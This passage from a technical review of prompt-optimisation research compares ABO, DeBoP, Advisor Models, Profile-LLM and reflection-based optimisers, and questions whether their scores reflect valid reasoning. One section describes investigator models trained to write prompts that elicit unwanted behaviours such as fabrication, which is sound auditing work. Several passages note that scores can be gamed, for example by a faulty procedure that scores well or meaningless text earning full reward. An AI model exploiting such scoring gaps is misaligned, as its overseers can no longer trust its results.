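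Ma and colleagues conclude that ABO had found a good procedure, but that the targets needed a demonstration to make them follow it. The object-counting prompt for Llama-2-70B-chat suggests another explanation. Only its demonstration shows the running count, so the ablation also removed the most useful part of the procedure. A target that followed the remaining text exactly would still have tried to sum a list. The demonstrations also show the required answer format, and some of the lost accuracy may be due to answers in the wrong format.

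The two comparisons show that neither an initial demonstration nor the final instructions alone can explain the gain. They don't show how well the final demonstration would do without instructions. If it scored close to 88.5%, ABO would be best understood as a way of writing a good worked example.

The results also do not isolate the effect of the diagnosis. One way to test it would be to have GPT-4 write many sets of steps with demonstrations, without seeing any errors, and keep the set that scores best. This method has performed as well as reflection in several comparisons of prompt optimisers. There is some evidence that the diagnosis mattered for object counting on Llama-2-70B-chat. The ten starting prompts reached only 48.5%, while the first revisions, which GPT-4 wrote after tracing errors to a step, reached 86.0%.

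### A wrong procedure with a high score

The best Navigate prompt for Llama-2-70B-chat scored 89.0%, but its procedure is wrong. It tells the target to start at 0 and track its position as a single number, adding steps forward or to the right and subtracting steps backward or to the left. If the number ends at 0, the target should answer that the walk returned to its start.

A position on a flat surface needs two numbers. With only one, two steps forward and two steps left come to 2 − 2 = 0, which counts as a return to the start although the walker is almost three steps away. The table applies the rule to this walk and two others, the prompt's demonstration and a question from the dataset.

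| Walk | Net steps forward | Net steps right | The prompt's number | Answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps, 5 steps, turn around, 6 steps, 2 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | Returned | Yes |
| 6 forward, 10 left, 8 left, 2 backward, 4 backward | 0 | −18 | −18 | Did not return | Yes |
| 2 forward, 2 left | 2 | −2 | 0 | Returned | No |

The prompt's rules for turning are vague, but on the most natural reading its number is always the net steps forward plus the net steps right. If a walk returns to its start, both are 0, so the rule gives the right answer. It fails only when a walk does not return but the two distances cancel out, so a target could use it and still do well on the test. The problem does not show up in the demonstration either, because the walk there stays on a straight line.

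Neither the prompt nor its accuracy shows how Llama-2-70B-chat solved the task. The model may sometimes have kept track of both directions instead of using this rule, and its 22 wrong answers out of 200 may have come from other mistakes.

ABO's repair step is also poorly suited to catching this kind of error. It looks for mistakes in how the target followed the steps, on the assumption that the steps themselves are sound. If the target follows a bad rule perfectly, there is no such mistake to find. GPT-4 could write a correct procedure for the task, since the best Navigate prompt for GPT-3.5-Turbo uses two coordinates and scored 98.5%. The single number may have suited Llama-2-70B-chat because it left less to calculate, but Ma and colleagues did not test the two procedures on the same model.

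Worked examples written by people can have similar faults. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, found errors in the published examples for at least three tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks from BIG-bench. One example for the Navigate task places the walker at (0, 7) after a move that ends at (0, 0). Ma and colleagues took their few-shot examples from the same published set.

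Schaeffer and colleagues then rewrote the examples for all 23 tasks so that the reasoning steps were invalid but the final answers were still correct. In one example, the reasoning is that today is in 2018 because tomorrow's date is in 2019. With the invalid reasoning, Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, was slightly less accurate on average than with valid reasoning, but more accurate than with examples that gave only answers. At least for Codex, part of the benefit of a demonstration must therefore come from something other than correct steps.

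This finding does not account for the object-counting result, because the running count replaces a sum that the target often got wrong with additions that it usually got right, and the effect is visible in the target's written answers. But the finding does mean that a rise in accuracy is weak evidence that a demonstration teaches a valid method, so someone has to check the method separately.

### Whether ABO is a different kind of method

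ABO is itself a form of prompt optimisation under Ma and colleagues' formula, because its steps and demonstration are part of the prompt and the score depends only on the final answer.

Optimising demonstrations together with instructions is not unusual either. MIPROv2 does so, and *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Optimization with Instruction-focused Heuristic-based Search Algorithm* (2025) has a category for methods that do. One subtype in that category starts with an instruction and generates examples to match, which is almost exactly what ABO's second step does.

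Some of ABO's prompts also resemble the output of any other optimiser. The best sarcasm prompt for Llama-2-70B-chat contains general advice about the task, which GPT-4 wrote as numbered points, such as looking for absurdity or exaggeration and remembering that a true statement can still be sarcastic. Detecting sarcasm has no obvious equivalent of splitting a sum into single additions.

ABO still searches differently from ProTeGi and similar methods, revising the step at which the target failed rather than the whole prompt. Its diagnosis is easier to check, because anyone can confirm that 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 is not 10, whereas it is hard to confirm that a model "misunderstood" what counts as the starting point. ABO also uses a demonstration to get the target to comply, while most instruction optimisers rely on better wording.

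These differences justify a separate name for the technique, but the claim that it optimises behaviour directly is too strong. ABO gives a full score to a target that follows none of the steps but guesses correctly, and it can keep a faulty procedure that happens to score well. To optimise behaviour fully, a method would also have to score the steps.

### Later methods based on steps

The closest later method is DeBoP, which Yang and colleagues introduced in *Direct Behavior Optimization* (2025). They developed it for small models that run on ordinary hardware and tested it on Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. Their paper does not cite ABO. Small models are often poor at diagnosing errors or rewriting instructions, so DeBoP optimises a demonstration, as ABO does, but without the diagnosis.

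The small model itself first writes several plans, each a list of key steps, and carries them out on 50 development examples. The program keeps demonstrations from plans that score well. It then picks one of six edits at random and has the model apply it to a demonstration. The edits include merging steps, splitting a step, adding missing detail, and removing the least important step. A tree search decides which versions to develop further, favouring those that have scored well but also trying some it has explored less.

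DeBoP also rewards one aspect of behaviour besides the answer. Its score for a demonstration is

Δ = α · accuracy + β · exp(−λT)

where T is the average time that the target takes per example. Yang and colleagues set α and β to 1 and λ to 0.5. If T is in seconds, as in their timing results, cutting the time from 7 seconds to 4 adds about 0.1, which is worth as much as ten percentage points of accuracy. The search therefore prefers short procedures, but it still does not check whether the steps are valid.

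On seven tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, DeBoP averaged 79.4% with the 8B model, compared with 69.7% for handwritten chain-of-thought examples. With the 3B model, the averages were 66.1% and 58.1%. The handwritten examples did better on a task about adjective order, scoring 95% to DeBoP's 82% with the 8B model. Yang and colleagues used 100 test examples per task and did not compare DeBoP with ProTeGi or other reflective optimisers.

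One experiment with DeBoP supports the idea that a procedure has to suit the target. The experiment gave the 3B model demonstrations from different models for two tasks, reading a table and calculating dates. The 3B model scored 44% and 42% without DeBoP, and 67% and 74% with its own optimised demonstrations. With demonstrations from the stronger GPT-3.5, it scored only 40% and 25%, worse than without DeBoP. On the table task, GPT-3.5 scored 79% without a demonstration and 85% with the 3B model's. On dates, the 3B model's demonstration lowered GPT-3.5's score from 85% to 75%.

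*FAPO* (2026) uses the other half of ABO, the search for the step that failed. It works on pipelines, in which a program calls a language model several times and passes the output of each call to the next. The system records the input and output of every step, then groups failures by likely cause, such as missing evidence or a badly formed output. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, proposes one change at a time. It starts with prompt edits, and changes a parameter or adds a step only if prompt edits seem insufficient and the task's rules allow it. A separate reviewer checks that each change does not leak data or alter the scoring.

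A pipeline reduces the need for a demonstration to make the target comply, because the program runs the steps in order and the target cannot skip one. The target can still carry out a step badly.

### Evidence from newer models

Ma and colleagues published their results in early 2024, and both of their target models are now old. Nobody appears to have published a replication of ABO on current models. DeBoP is not a replication, because it uses a different search and shares only the sarcasm task with ABO.

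The version of object counting that Ma and colleagues used would no longer be a useful test, since GPT-3.5-Turbo already scored 98.5% on it with three worked examples. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) introduced a much harder version. The two best models it evaluated scored 90.0% and 76.5% on that version, and no other model scored above 11%. ABO helped most when the target kept failing at one simple operation, so a fair test today would need tasks on which current models have a comparable weakness.

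*Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) provides more evidence on ABO's two ingredients, written instructions and demonstrations. It used MIPRO, the optimiser MIPROv2 is named after, to expand a one-sentence instruction into about 40 sentences for several Claude models. As in ABO, combining optimised instructions with examples of human reasoning worked better than using either alone. But the more capable models also benefited more from the instructions alone, whereas the targets in ABO's ablation benefited little from theirs. More capable models may therefore rely less on a demonstration to make use of written steps.

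The best number of demonstrations also seems to vary with the model. Yang and colleagues found that giving Llama 3 8B three demonstrations instead of one lowered its accuracy from 83% to 64% on the table task and from 84% to 66% on dates. They suggest the longer prompt scattered the small model's attention. The Claude models kept improving with up to 300 demonstrations.

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, found that the same kind of edit can help on one task and hurt on another. They analysed 2,095 revisions that MIPROv2 had made to prompts for newer models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They compared revisions that added a given feature with revisions that did not, and weighted the data to account for differences between the prompts before revision.

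Revisions that added words such as "step", "first" and "then" were associated with gains of 4.5 points on logical tasks and 7.5 points on sequential tasks, such as joining the last letters of a series of words, but with a loss of 5.1 points on questions that require several facts. This pattern is consistent with ABO's larger gains on counting and navigation, which also involve a fixed sequence of operations.

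The pattern for demonstrations was less clear. Adding them was associated with lower scores on sequential tasks and higher scores in mathematics. Gong and Wen estimated the gain in mathematics at 32 points when they counted the demonstrations, but at 1.7 points when they used GPT-4o's ratings of them. None of the results for step words or demonstrations remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. An optimiser also tends to change several things at once, so Gong and Wen do not claim that a particular edit caused the change in score.

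## The case for steering each response, or steering towards a chosen trait

If the same edit can help with one kind of question and hurt with another, a single fixed prompt has to be a compromise. *ExecTune* (2026), which presents a way of guiding models through text, notes that fixed prompts may fall short when tasks keep changing or users want different things. To address this, a method can write new text for every input, change the score so that the search favours a chosen behaviour instead of correct answers, or do both.

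### Advice written for each input

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, train a small model to advise a larger one. Their method, Advisor Models, repeats four steps:

1. The advisor reads an input, such as a person's tax details, and writes several alternative pieces of advice.
2. The target answers the input with each piece of advice in its prompt.
3. A score function turns each answer into a reward.
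4. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Agrawal and colleagues compared with GEPA, adjusts the advisor's weights to make the better advice more likely.

After training, the advisor writes a piece of advice for each new input, whereas GEPA's optimiser is no longer used once it has found a prompt.

Three of the tasks need specialised knowledge. In the first, the target calculates a person's tax from the full filing instructions. The advisor comments on its first attempt, and the target revises its answer. In the second, the target translates Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, into English. The score is chrF, which measures how closely the characters match a reference translation. In the third, the target fixes problems in a Python code library, with new advice every five steps. A failed fix scores 0, and a successful one scores 0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps)/40, so a fix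 in 20 steps scores 0.75 and a fix in 10 scores 0.875.

| Task | Target | No advice | Untrained advisor | GEPA | Trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, % correct | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8 | 52.0 | 58.4 | 76.8 |
| Kalamang, chrF | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 33.2 | 33.0 | 45.8 |
| Code, % fixed | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2 | 52.6 | – | 61.2 |
| Code, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 13.7 | – | 14.4 |

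Asawa and colleagues let GEPA use the reward function as many times as the advisor did in training. They didn't run GEPA on the code task, which was expensive and involved many turns. On that task they instead told the target to be efficient, which made no measurable difference.

The untrained advisor also wrote new text for every input, yet it lowered accuracy on tax and had no effect on translation, so tailoring the text is not enough alone. The trained advisor's advantage over GEPA could come from the tailoring, the training or both, since GEPA does neither. Testing a model trained to write one shared prompt would help to separate the two. *RLPE* (2026) favours such models because an advisor has to run alongside the target on every query, which makes it harder to use at scale. The test sets were also small. The tax test had 25 examples, so the gain of 12 points is three more correct answers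 on average.

### Learning what a particular person wants

The other three tasks involve hidden preferences. In one, the target writes a review for a named person who has a preferred length, P. A review of L words earns

reward = 1 / (1 + |L − P| / P)

One person, Matei, wants a ten-word review, so a 20-word review earns a reward of 0.5. Before training, the advisor invented a preference for him and recommended 500 to 600 words; after training, it recommended eight to ten. Its average reward across everyone in the test was 0.94, and it did about as well at learning preferred reading levels and styles of mathematical explanation.

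GEPA barely improved on the unoptimised prompt in these tasks, although Asawa and colleagues consulted its developers to make the comparison fair. The only feedback on preferences was a number, so GEPA had little of the written feedback it was designed to use. The advisor's instructions also included a hint to think about length. Without the hint, the advisor reached the same score but needed 20 passes through the training data instead of five.

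Asawa and colleagues also wrote a fixed prompt that listed everyone's true preferences, but even this prompt scored lower than the advisor. With 100 people, it raised the average reward only from 0.62 to 0.63, while the advisor raised it to 0.85. The target model was GPT-4o mini, and a stronger model might make better use of a long list.

### Moving an advisor to another target

Training an advisor on 200 examples for 20 passes, with eight pieces of advice per example in each pass, takes 32,000 calls to the target model. Asawa and colleagues estimated that this would cost thousands of dollars with GPT-5, so they trained the advisors with cheaper targets and then used them with other models without further training.

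| Task | Target in training | New target | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, % correct | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 | 31.2 | 53.6 |
| Kalamang, chrF | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Kalamang, chrF | GPT-4o mini | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| Code, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |
| Code, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
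| Review length, reward | GPT-4o mini | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.433 | 0.836 |

The advice helped every new target, but two figures in the abstract are misleading. The abstract reports a 71% improvement for GPT-5 on tax, but this is relative to a very low starting score, which Asawa and colleagues could not explain. GPT-5 with advice still did worse than GPT-4.1 mini without it. The abstract also gives 24.6% as the reduction in steps for Gemini 3 Pro, but that was the reduction for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3 Pro took 17% fewer steps.

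An advisor can pass on knowledge it picked up in training, which a search over short instructions can hardly do. Asawa and colleagues think this is why the Kalamang advisor helped GPT-4o mini much more than it helped GPT-5, which already translated far better. An advisor may have nothing to pass on when the target already knows the subject. An advisor trained on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, gave GPT-4o mini no significant improvement.

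Anthropic sells a different arrangement, in which the advisor is the stronger model and needs no special training. *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a cheap model that does the task and consults Claude Opus when it gets stuck. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Claude Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus as its advisor. This arrangement relies on the cheap model to ask for help at the right time, but when Asawa and colleagues let their targets decide when to ask, they rarely did.

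### An earlier method based on preferences

Before Advisor Models, researchers were already training models to rewrite individual prompts. *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) started with public datasets in which people or AI models had chosen the better of two responses to a prompt. ChatGPT compared the two responses and rewrote the prompt to ask for the qualities that made one better. Cheng and colleagues then trained Llama-2-7B-chat as a general rewriter on about 14,000 pairs of original and rewritten prompts. Unlike an advisor, it learned from these fixed pairs and received no reward for the target model's answers.

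With GPT-4 as the judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses to the trained rewriter's prompts won 22 percentage points more often than its responses to the originals. The margin was only 4.6 points when GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote the prompts itself, without the preference data. When GPT-4 and Claude 2 answered the trained rewriter's prompts, the margins were 10.1 and 8.8 points.

Cheng and colleagues also report that rewriting outperformed two ways of training the target on preferences, PPO and DPO. It beat PPO by 13.8 points on the 7B version of the open model Vicuna and by 7.9 on the 13B version. It effectively tied with DPO, with leads of 0.2 and 0.9 points. Combining rewriting with either kind of training worked better than the training alone.

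Rewriting a user's prompt can change the material the user wanted the target model to work on, a risk that giving separate advice avoids. When the prompt asked for a summary, the rewriter tended to alter the passage as well as the instruction, so the target model would summarise the wrong text. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of long prompts in the training data.

### How close rewriting can come to fine-tuning

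Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, which changes its weights. Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *Align-Pro* (2025), asked how much reward a user gives up by training a rewriter and leaving the target alone. They proved an upper limit on the loss:

J(fine-tuned) − J(rewriter) ≤ R·A + R·B − λ·K

J is the average reward, and R is the largest possible reward. A measures how much the fine-tuned target's responses differ from the original target's. B measures how much the original target's responses change when it receives the initial rewriter's version of a prompt instead of the user's. Both are total variation distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions of responses to 1 for distributions with no overlap. K, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the rewriter from its initial version, and λ controls how heavily training penalises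 that movement.

Suppose R is 1, A is 0.3, B is 0.1 and λ·K is 0.15. The loss is then at most 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.15 = 0.25. If the fine-tuned target averages 0.8, the original target with the rewriter must average at least 0.55.

The proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and R and that the same reward function scores both systems. It also assumes that the rewriter exactly maximises its training objective, the average reward minus λ·K, whereas real training only approximates this.

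Trivedi and colleagues infer that a limited change to the rewriter can be enough to match fine-tuning. The theorem does not establish this, because λ and the rewards determine K, and λ·K may never grow large enough to cancel the other two terms.

The limit can also be much too pessimistic. Suppose the initial rewriter is equally likely to pick either of two versions of a prompt, one that always earns a reward of 1 and one that always earns 0. With λ at 0.01, the optimal rewriter almost always picks the good version, which raises the average reward by 0.5. But K can't exceed 0.69 in this case, so λ·K lowers the limit by less than 0.007. The theorem guarantees a minimum performance in some cases, but it is a poor guide to how well a rewriter will do. Trivedi and colleagues did not prove a lower limit on the loss, and they note that the target's abilities restrict what any rewriter can achieve.

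A stricter result applies to soft prompts, which are strings of trainable numbers instead of words. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that a single-layer transformer cannot memorise certain sets of examples through a soft prompt, however long it is. Real language models have many layers, so the result does not directly apply to them.

In one test, on Kalamang, Asawa and colleagues measured how much improvement is lost by training an advisor instead of the target model. They used Qwen2.5 7B, an open model, as the target so that they could also train it directly. Its score rose from 31.2 to 39.0 with a trained 3B advisor and to 42.4 with direct training, so the advisor achieved about 70% of the gain from direct training without changing the target.

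### Making a personality trait the score

The tax advisor's reward depends on correct answers. In *Profile-LLM*, Dai, Shie and colleagues (2025) instead score a single fixed prompt on how strongly the target expresses a personality trait. They search for the prompt with OPRO, using Llama 3.1 8B as both optimiser and target.

The score comes from TRAIT, a questionnaire of everyday situations with four possible responses to each, two of them typical of people with more of the trait. The target gets a point on a question if it picks one of those two responses in both the original wording and a paraphrase. Dai and colleagues hid the multiple-choice format from the optimiser to keep it from writing prompts that exploited the format. The table gives percentage scores on 800 test questions per trait.

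| Trait | No added prompt | Description of the trait | Portrait written by GPT-3.5 | Optimised profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 38.6 | 70.6 | 81.9 | 84.6 |
| Conscientiousness | 61.5 | 91.8 | 91.9 | 92.1 |
| Extraversion | 28.9 | 67.9 | 62.6 | 71.9 |
| Agreeableness | 51.2 | 78.3 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Neuroticism | 16.3 | 43.4 | 24.8 | 87.0 |

The optimised profile came first for every trait, but by a wide margin only for neuroticism, which the target expressed least to begin with. On a second questionnaire, in which the target rated statements about itself, the profile came first for two of the five traits.

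Larger models needed less help. When Dai and colleagues gave the same profiles to Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, the plain description scored 88.4% against 79.5% for extraversion.

They also suggest stopping the search early to get a milder version of a trait. This is plausible for openness, extraversion and neuroticism, whose scores rose steadily during the search, but the scores for agreeableness and conscientiousness levelled off quickly. With Gemma 3 27B, changing "a bit" to "very" in a one-line prompt raised extraversion from 71.9% to 89.8% but left openness almost unchanged.

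### Searching for inputs that bring out a behaviour

Auditors can use a similar search to find unwanted behaviour before a model is released. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train an investigator model that reads a description of a behaviour, such as making up facts, and writes prompts likely to bring it out in a given target model. The investigator gets more reward when the target's response fits the description. Training also favours varied and natural wording, because otherwise the investigator may repeat one kind of prompt. The trained investigator can handle many behaviours without a new search for each.

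Rare behaviours are hard to train for because almost every attempt gets no reward. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, the research lab Transluce describes a lower bound on how prone the target model is to a behaviour, which gives the investigator model a smoother reward to learn from.

A successful investigation shows that some prompt can produce the behaviour, but not how often ordinary users would see it. That depends on how closely the investigator's prompts resemble theirs.

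### What the methods control and what they score

These methods are meant to control different things. In the table, a disposition is a tendency that shows up across many situations, while a style or preference concerns how the target presents a particular answer.

| What the method aims to control | Example | What earns a high score | What the score leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Tax advisor | The correct amount | How the target calculated it |
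| Output format | GEPA on IFBench | Keeping to the stated rules | Whether the content is true or useful |
| Reasoning procedure | ABO | The correct final answer | Whether the steps are valid and the target followed them |
| Style or preference | Review advisor | The preferred length | Whether the review is any good |
| Disposition | Profile-LLM | Answers typical of the trait | Behaviour in open conversation, and accuracy on other tasks |

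ABO's optimiser rewrites the procedure, but its score counts only correct answers. In every other example in the table, the score measures what the method revises. Profile-LLM, for instance, scores the behaviour it is meant to change, so a prompt can succeed only by changing the target's choices on the questionnaire.

Scoring behaviour has a weakness too, because the score may capture only part of what people mean by the behaviour. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may miss much of how a model expresses personality. Their optimised profiles are also short life stories, such as one about leading a mural project in an Indian village. A target with that profile might mention the village in unrelated conversations, and the questionnaire would not detect it. In the review task, ten meaningless words would also earn Matei's full reward.

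A score can combine an outcome with a behaviour, as the reward for fixing code does by measuring both whether the fix succeeded and how many steps it took. The untrained advisor saved slightly more steps than the trained one, but it caused some fixes to fail. Training with the combined reward restored the original success rate. The reward measures nothing else, so advice that saved steps by producing code that is hard to maintain would score just as well.

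## Does the optimiser find the real cause of failure?

Explicit reflection and ABO both depend on the optimiser to work out why the target failed. Ma and colleagues argue that GPT-4, their optimiser, often did not do so. They think it guessed at causes from its prior knowledge of the task, and that the errors it was shown had little influence on its diagnoses. A rising score doesn't show that a diagnosis was right, because selecting among many prompts can find a better one even when the diagnosis is wrong.

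### Explaining errors that never happened

Ma and colleagues tested their suspicion by giving GPT-4 false errors instead of real ones. They flipped the target's answers to all the training questions and drew examples at random from the altered set. On a task with two possible answers, such as Navigate, a flip turns a right answer into a wrong one, so GPT-4 had to explain mistakes that the target had not made. The rest of the search stayed the same.

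If the improvement depended on accurate diagnosis, the false errors should have led to worse prompts. With Llama-2-70B-chat as the target, the false errors made little difference on Navigate, sarcasm and question selection, with either ProTeGi or APO-Sum. On object counting, scores were slightly lower with false errors, but the best scores were still close to the best with real errors.

Ma and colleagues then compared the diagnoses GPT-4 wrote about object counting in three cases: real errors by Llama-2-70B-chat, real errors by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Llama's flipped answers. They pooled the diagnoses from all three cases and used GPT-4 to group them by the problem described, so that the groups would match across cases. The same groups dominated in each case. Groups that appeared in only one case generally made up less than 2% of that case's diagnoses.

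In one of the two largest groups of diagnoses, GPT-4 suggested that the target model was not counting "a" or "an" as one. This group made up 20% of the diagnoses of Llama's real errors, 22.7% of those of GPT-3.5-Turbo's real errors and 12% of those of the flipped answers. Ma and colleagues doubt that this was the true cause for both models. GPT-4 sometimes raised the same problem even when the prompt already contained a clear rule about it.

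Their third measure is how often GPT-4 repeated itself about the same prompt as that prompt evolved:

repetition rate = [ I(f₁) + I(f₂) + … + I(f_N) ] / N

The repeat rate is the share of new diagnoses in a round that fall into the same group as an earlier diagnosis of that prompt. Suppose the earlier diagnoses of a prompt concerned "a" and "an", and mistakes in addition. If the next three concern "a" and "an", addition, and irrelevant items, two are repeats and the rate is 67%. In the experiment, the rate stayed above 50% from the second step onwards, so more than half of the problems GPT-4 raised in those steps were ones that an earlier revision should have fixed.

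### Other explanations

Scores were similar in the experiment with false errors, but that doesn't show that the diagnoses were equally uninformative. In the same study, resampling, which uses no diagnosis, did about as well as reflection on many tasks. If a search can do that well through selection alone, its final score is a poor way to tell good diagnoses from bad ones.

The false errors also contained real information, because GPT-4 still saw genuine questions with their correct answers. Chen's DCPS later showed that an optimiser can write good prompts from ordinary examples. Llama-2-70B-chat scored below 50% on object counting, so a random sample of its training questions probably included many that it had failed, though its answers had been altered. A stricter control would have shown GPT-4 no examples.

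The diagnoses are more direct evidence than the scores. If the target answered a question correctly, any explanation of its "mistake" must be wrong, but GPT-4 gave its usual explanations anyway. The complaint about "a" and "an" was less common for the flipped answers (12%) than for the real errors (20%). The real errors may have had some influence on the diagnoses, or the difference may be due to chance.

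Repeating a diagnosis is ambiguous too, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4 may have named a real problem and then failed to write a prompt that solved it, in which case naming it again was correct. The repetition rate also tends to rise as a prompt's history gets longer. If GPT-4 picked each diagnosis at random from ten equally common types, three per round, about 27% would be repeats in the second round, 47% in the third and 61% in the fourth. By that standard, a rate above 50% is striking in the second round but not in later ones.

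At least some diagnoses were useful, because one or two initial rounds of reflection could improve on resampling alone. However, a second round did not reliably improve on the first. Ma and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 made valid changes in some rounds and repetitive guesses in others, which is more moderate than the claim about false errors might suggest.

All of this concerns GPT-4 as it was in early 2024. Later studies have used other optimisers and better controls.

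### What the optimiser learns from failures

In September 2026, Zhou and Cheng compared nine strategies for reflection, including a version without examples. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, was both optimiser and target. All nine strategies used the same search, which adapts GEPA's Pareto front. In each of 20 rounds, the target answered 20 training questions and the optimiser wrote five revisions. For most strategies, the program tried each revision on three examples and ran a fuller evaluation only if at least one revision beat the old prompt.

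The table shows test scores as percentages, averaged over three evaluations of the final prompt. OlympiadBench contains competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| What the optimiser saw | LiveBench-Math | OlympiadBench | IFBench | HotpotQA | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt, no revision | 34.0 | 62.7 | 30.0 | 37.6 | 65.3 | 45.9 |
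| Failures only | 67.7 | 70.2 | 32.3 | 36.9 | 62.2 | 53.9 |
| Random mix of failures and successes | 47.3 | 62.9 | 32.5 | 40.2 | 64.9 | 49.6 |
| Balanced mix | 62.2 | 68.9 | 36.2 | 36.9 | 62.7 | 53.4 |
| No examples | 40.8 | 67.8 | 29.5 | 36.7 | 61.8 | 47.3 |
| No examples, with the three-example test | 46.3 | 68.2 | 36.5 | 37.6 | 63.3 | 50.4 |
| No examples and random mix in turn | 46.6 | 66.2 | 34.5 | 45.3 | 62.7 | 51.1 |

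The other three strategies used the random mix and averaged between 48% and 51%. In one, the model judged which revision to try. In another, the optimiser's instructions requested facts about the subject, and in the third they prohibited them.

Revising from failures raised scores by an average of 8.0 points, against 1.4 for revising without examples, but 6.7 of the 8.0 points came from LiveBench-Math. On the other four datasets, revising from failures raised scores by an average of only 1.5 points, compared with 2.5 for revising without examples when the program applied the three-example test.

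The GPQA score fell by 3.1 points with the failures-only strategy, and every strategy that changed the GPQA prompt lowered the score at least slightly. Some of these differences are noise. The model-as-judge strategy kept the starting GPQA prompt, which scored 66.4% in one set of evaluations and 65.3% in another. The failures-only strategy's 0.7-point fall on HotpotQA is also noise, because that search kept the starting prompt.

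The LiveBench-Math results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that seeing errors makes no difference. The optimiser that saw failures reached 67.7%, over 20 points more than the one that saw nothing, though both had the same three-example test. Zhou and Cheng suggest that failures helped it write better general procedures for reasoning, but do not claim to have established this. The questions require exact answer formats, and answers that hit the length limit count as wrong, so the optimiser may have learned about format or length instead. Each search ran only once, and a 9-billion-parameter model diagnosing its own errors may miss causes that a stronger optimiser would find.

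### Giving the optimiser better evidence

A handful of failures may have several unrelated causes, and the optimiser cannot see what the target does correctly on similar questions. In *Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization*, Koh, Zhan and colleagues (2026) use a decision tree to split the training examples by features such as answer length and find a group with many errors. The optimiser then reads the rule that defines the group, along with some of the group's failures and successes, and proposes an edit intended to correct the failures without spoiling the successes. The program accepts the edit only if the validation score rises.

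On HotpotQA, one such edit raised GPT-4.1 mini's test score from 51.4% to 60.4%. The failures in the chosen group were mostly near misses in which the target gave a sentence or description instead of a short answer. The edit was an instruction to return only the exact short answer found in the text. This diagnosis is easy to check against the outputs, but it concerns the form of the answer rather than a fault in reasoning.

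Without the successes, the edit reached only 54.6%. With failures and successes drawn at random instead of from one group, it reached 59.0%, so the contrast between them seems to have mattered much more than the tree. The experiment covers only one dataset and one run. Zhou and Cheng's balanced mix averaged half a point less than failures alone, so successes do not always help.

In a second edit, a reasonable diagnosis led to a bad prompt. The optimiser noticed that some short answers left out necessary qualifiers and wrote an instruction to correct this, but the instruction also affected many answers that did not have the problem. On the validation set, the new prompt fixed seven answers and broke 36, so the program rejected it.

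*Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization* (Singh, Yadav and Blanco, 2026) collects all the errors before changing anything. It runs the target five times on a set of problems. For every failure, the optimiser identifies the earliest point where the reasoning went wrong, what the mistake was and why it led to the wrong answer. The optimiser sorts the failures into categories, and the program discards categories that affect only one problem. The optimiser then writes advice on the ten most common categories, with a wrong and a right example for each.

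With GPT-4.1 as the optimiser and GPT-4.1 mini as the target, this method averaged 69.1% on six benchmarks, compared with 67.7% for GEPA and 66.1% for plain chain of thought. During optimisation it used about a third as many tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) as GEPA. But the categories account for only part of the gain. In a test on two of the benchmarks, the full method improved the average by 4.2 points, and a version that gave the optimiser ten raw failures instead of categories improved it by 2.8.

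Some of the advice is also very general. The first category for AIME, the mathematics competition, is algebraic or geometric calculation error, and the advice begins "Double-check every algebraic manipulation and calculation step". An optimiser could write that without seeing any failures. The categories may describe the errors accurately but be too broad to identify what caused them.

In *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026) let the optimiser call a diagnostic function that runs the current prompt on the whole training set. A separate model writes up to three diagnoses of each wrong answer. The function groups these diagnoses and reports the most common types. The optimiser then revises the prompt using this report and those from earlier rounds. With GPT-5 as the optimiser and GPT-4.1 as the target, the HotpotQA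 score rose from 55.5% to 68.4%.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also checked whether particular diagnoses led to particular edits. On HotpotQA, edits about tracing relations between facts were more common after errors in combining facts, but edits about the form of the answer followed almost every kind of error. On Formula, a set of financial calculations, many diagnoses were followed by much the same safeguards. These are associations between diagnoses and edits, so they do not show that the diagnoses were correct.

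The same study gives some support to the more charitable explanation of GPT-4's repetitions, which is that the target kept failing in the same way. Some types of failure persisted through several revisions, and the longest-lasting ones were mostly specific to the task, such as errors in algebra or in choosing a financial formula. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues think that changing the prompt may not be able to fix some of these.

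The quality of the optimiser also mattered, as replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini lowered the average final score over the three tasks from 74.3% to 68.5%. GPT-4's poor diagnoses in 2024 are therefore an unreliable guide to what current models can do, although the higher score with GPT-5 could also be due to better-written prompts.

### Testing a suspected cause

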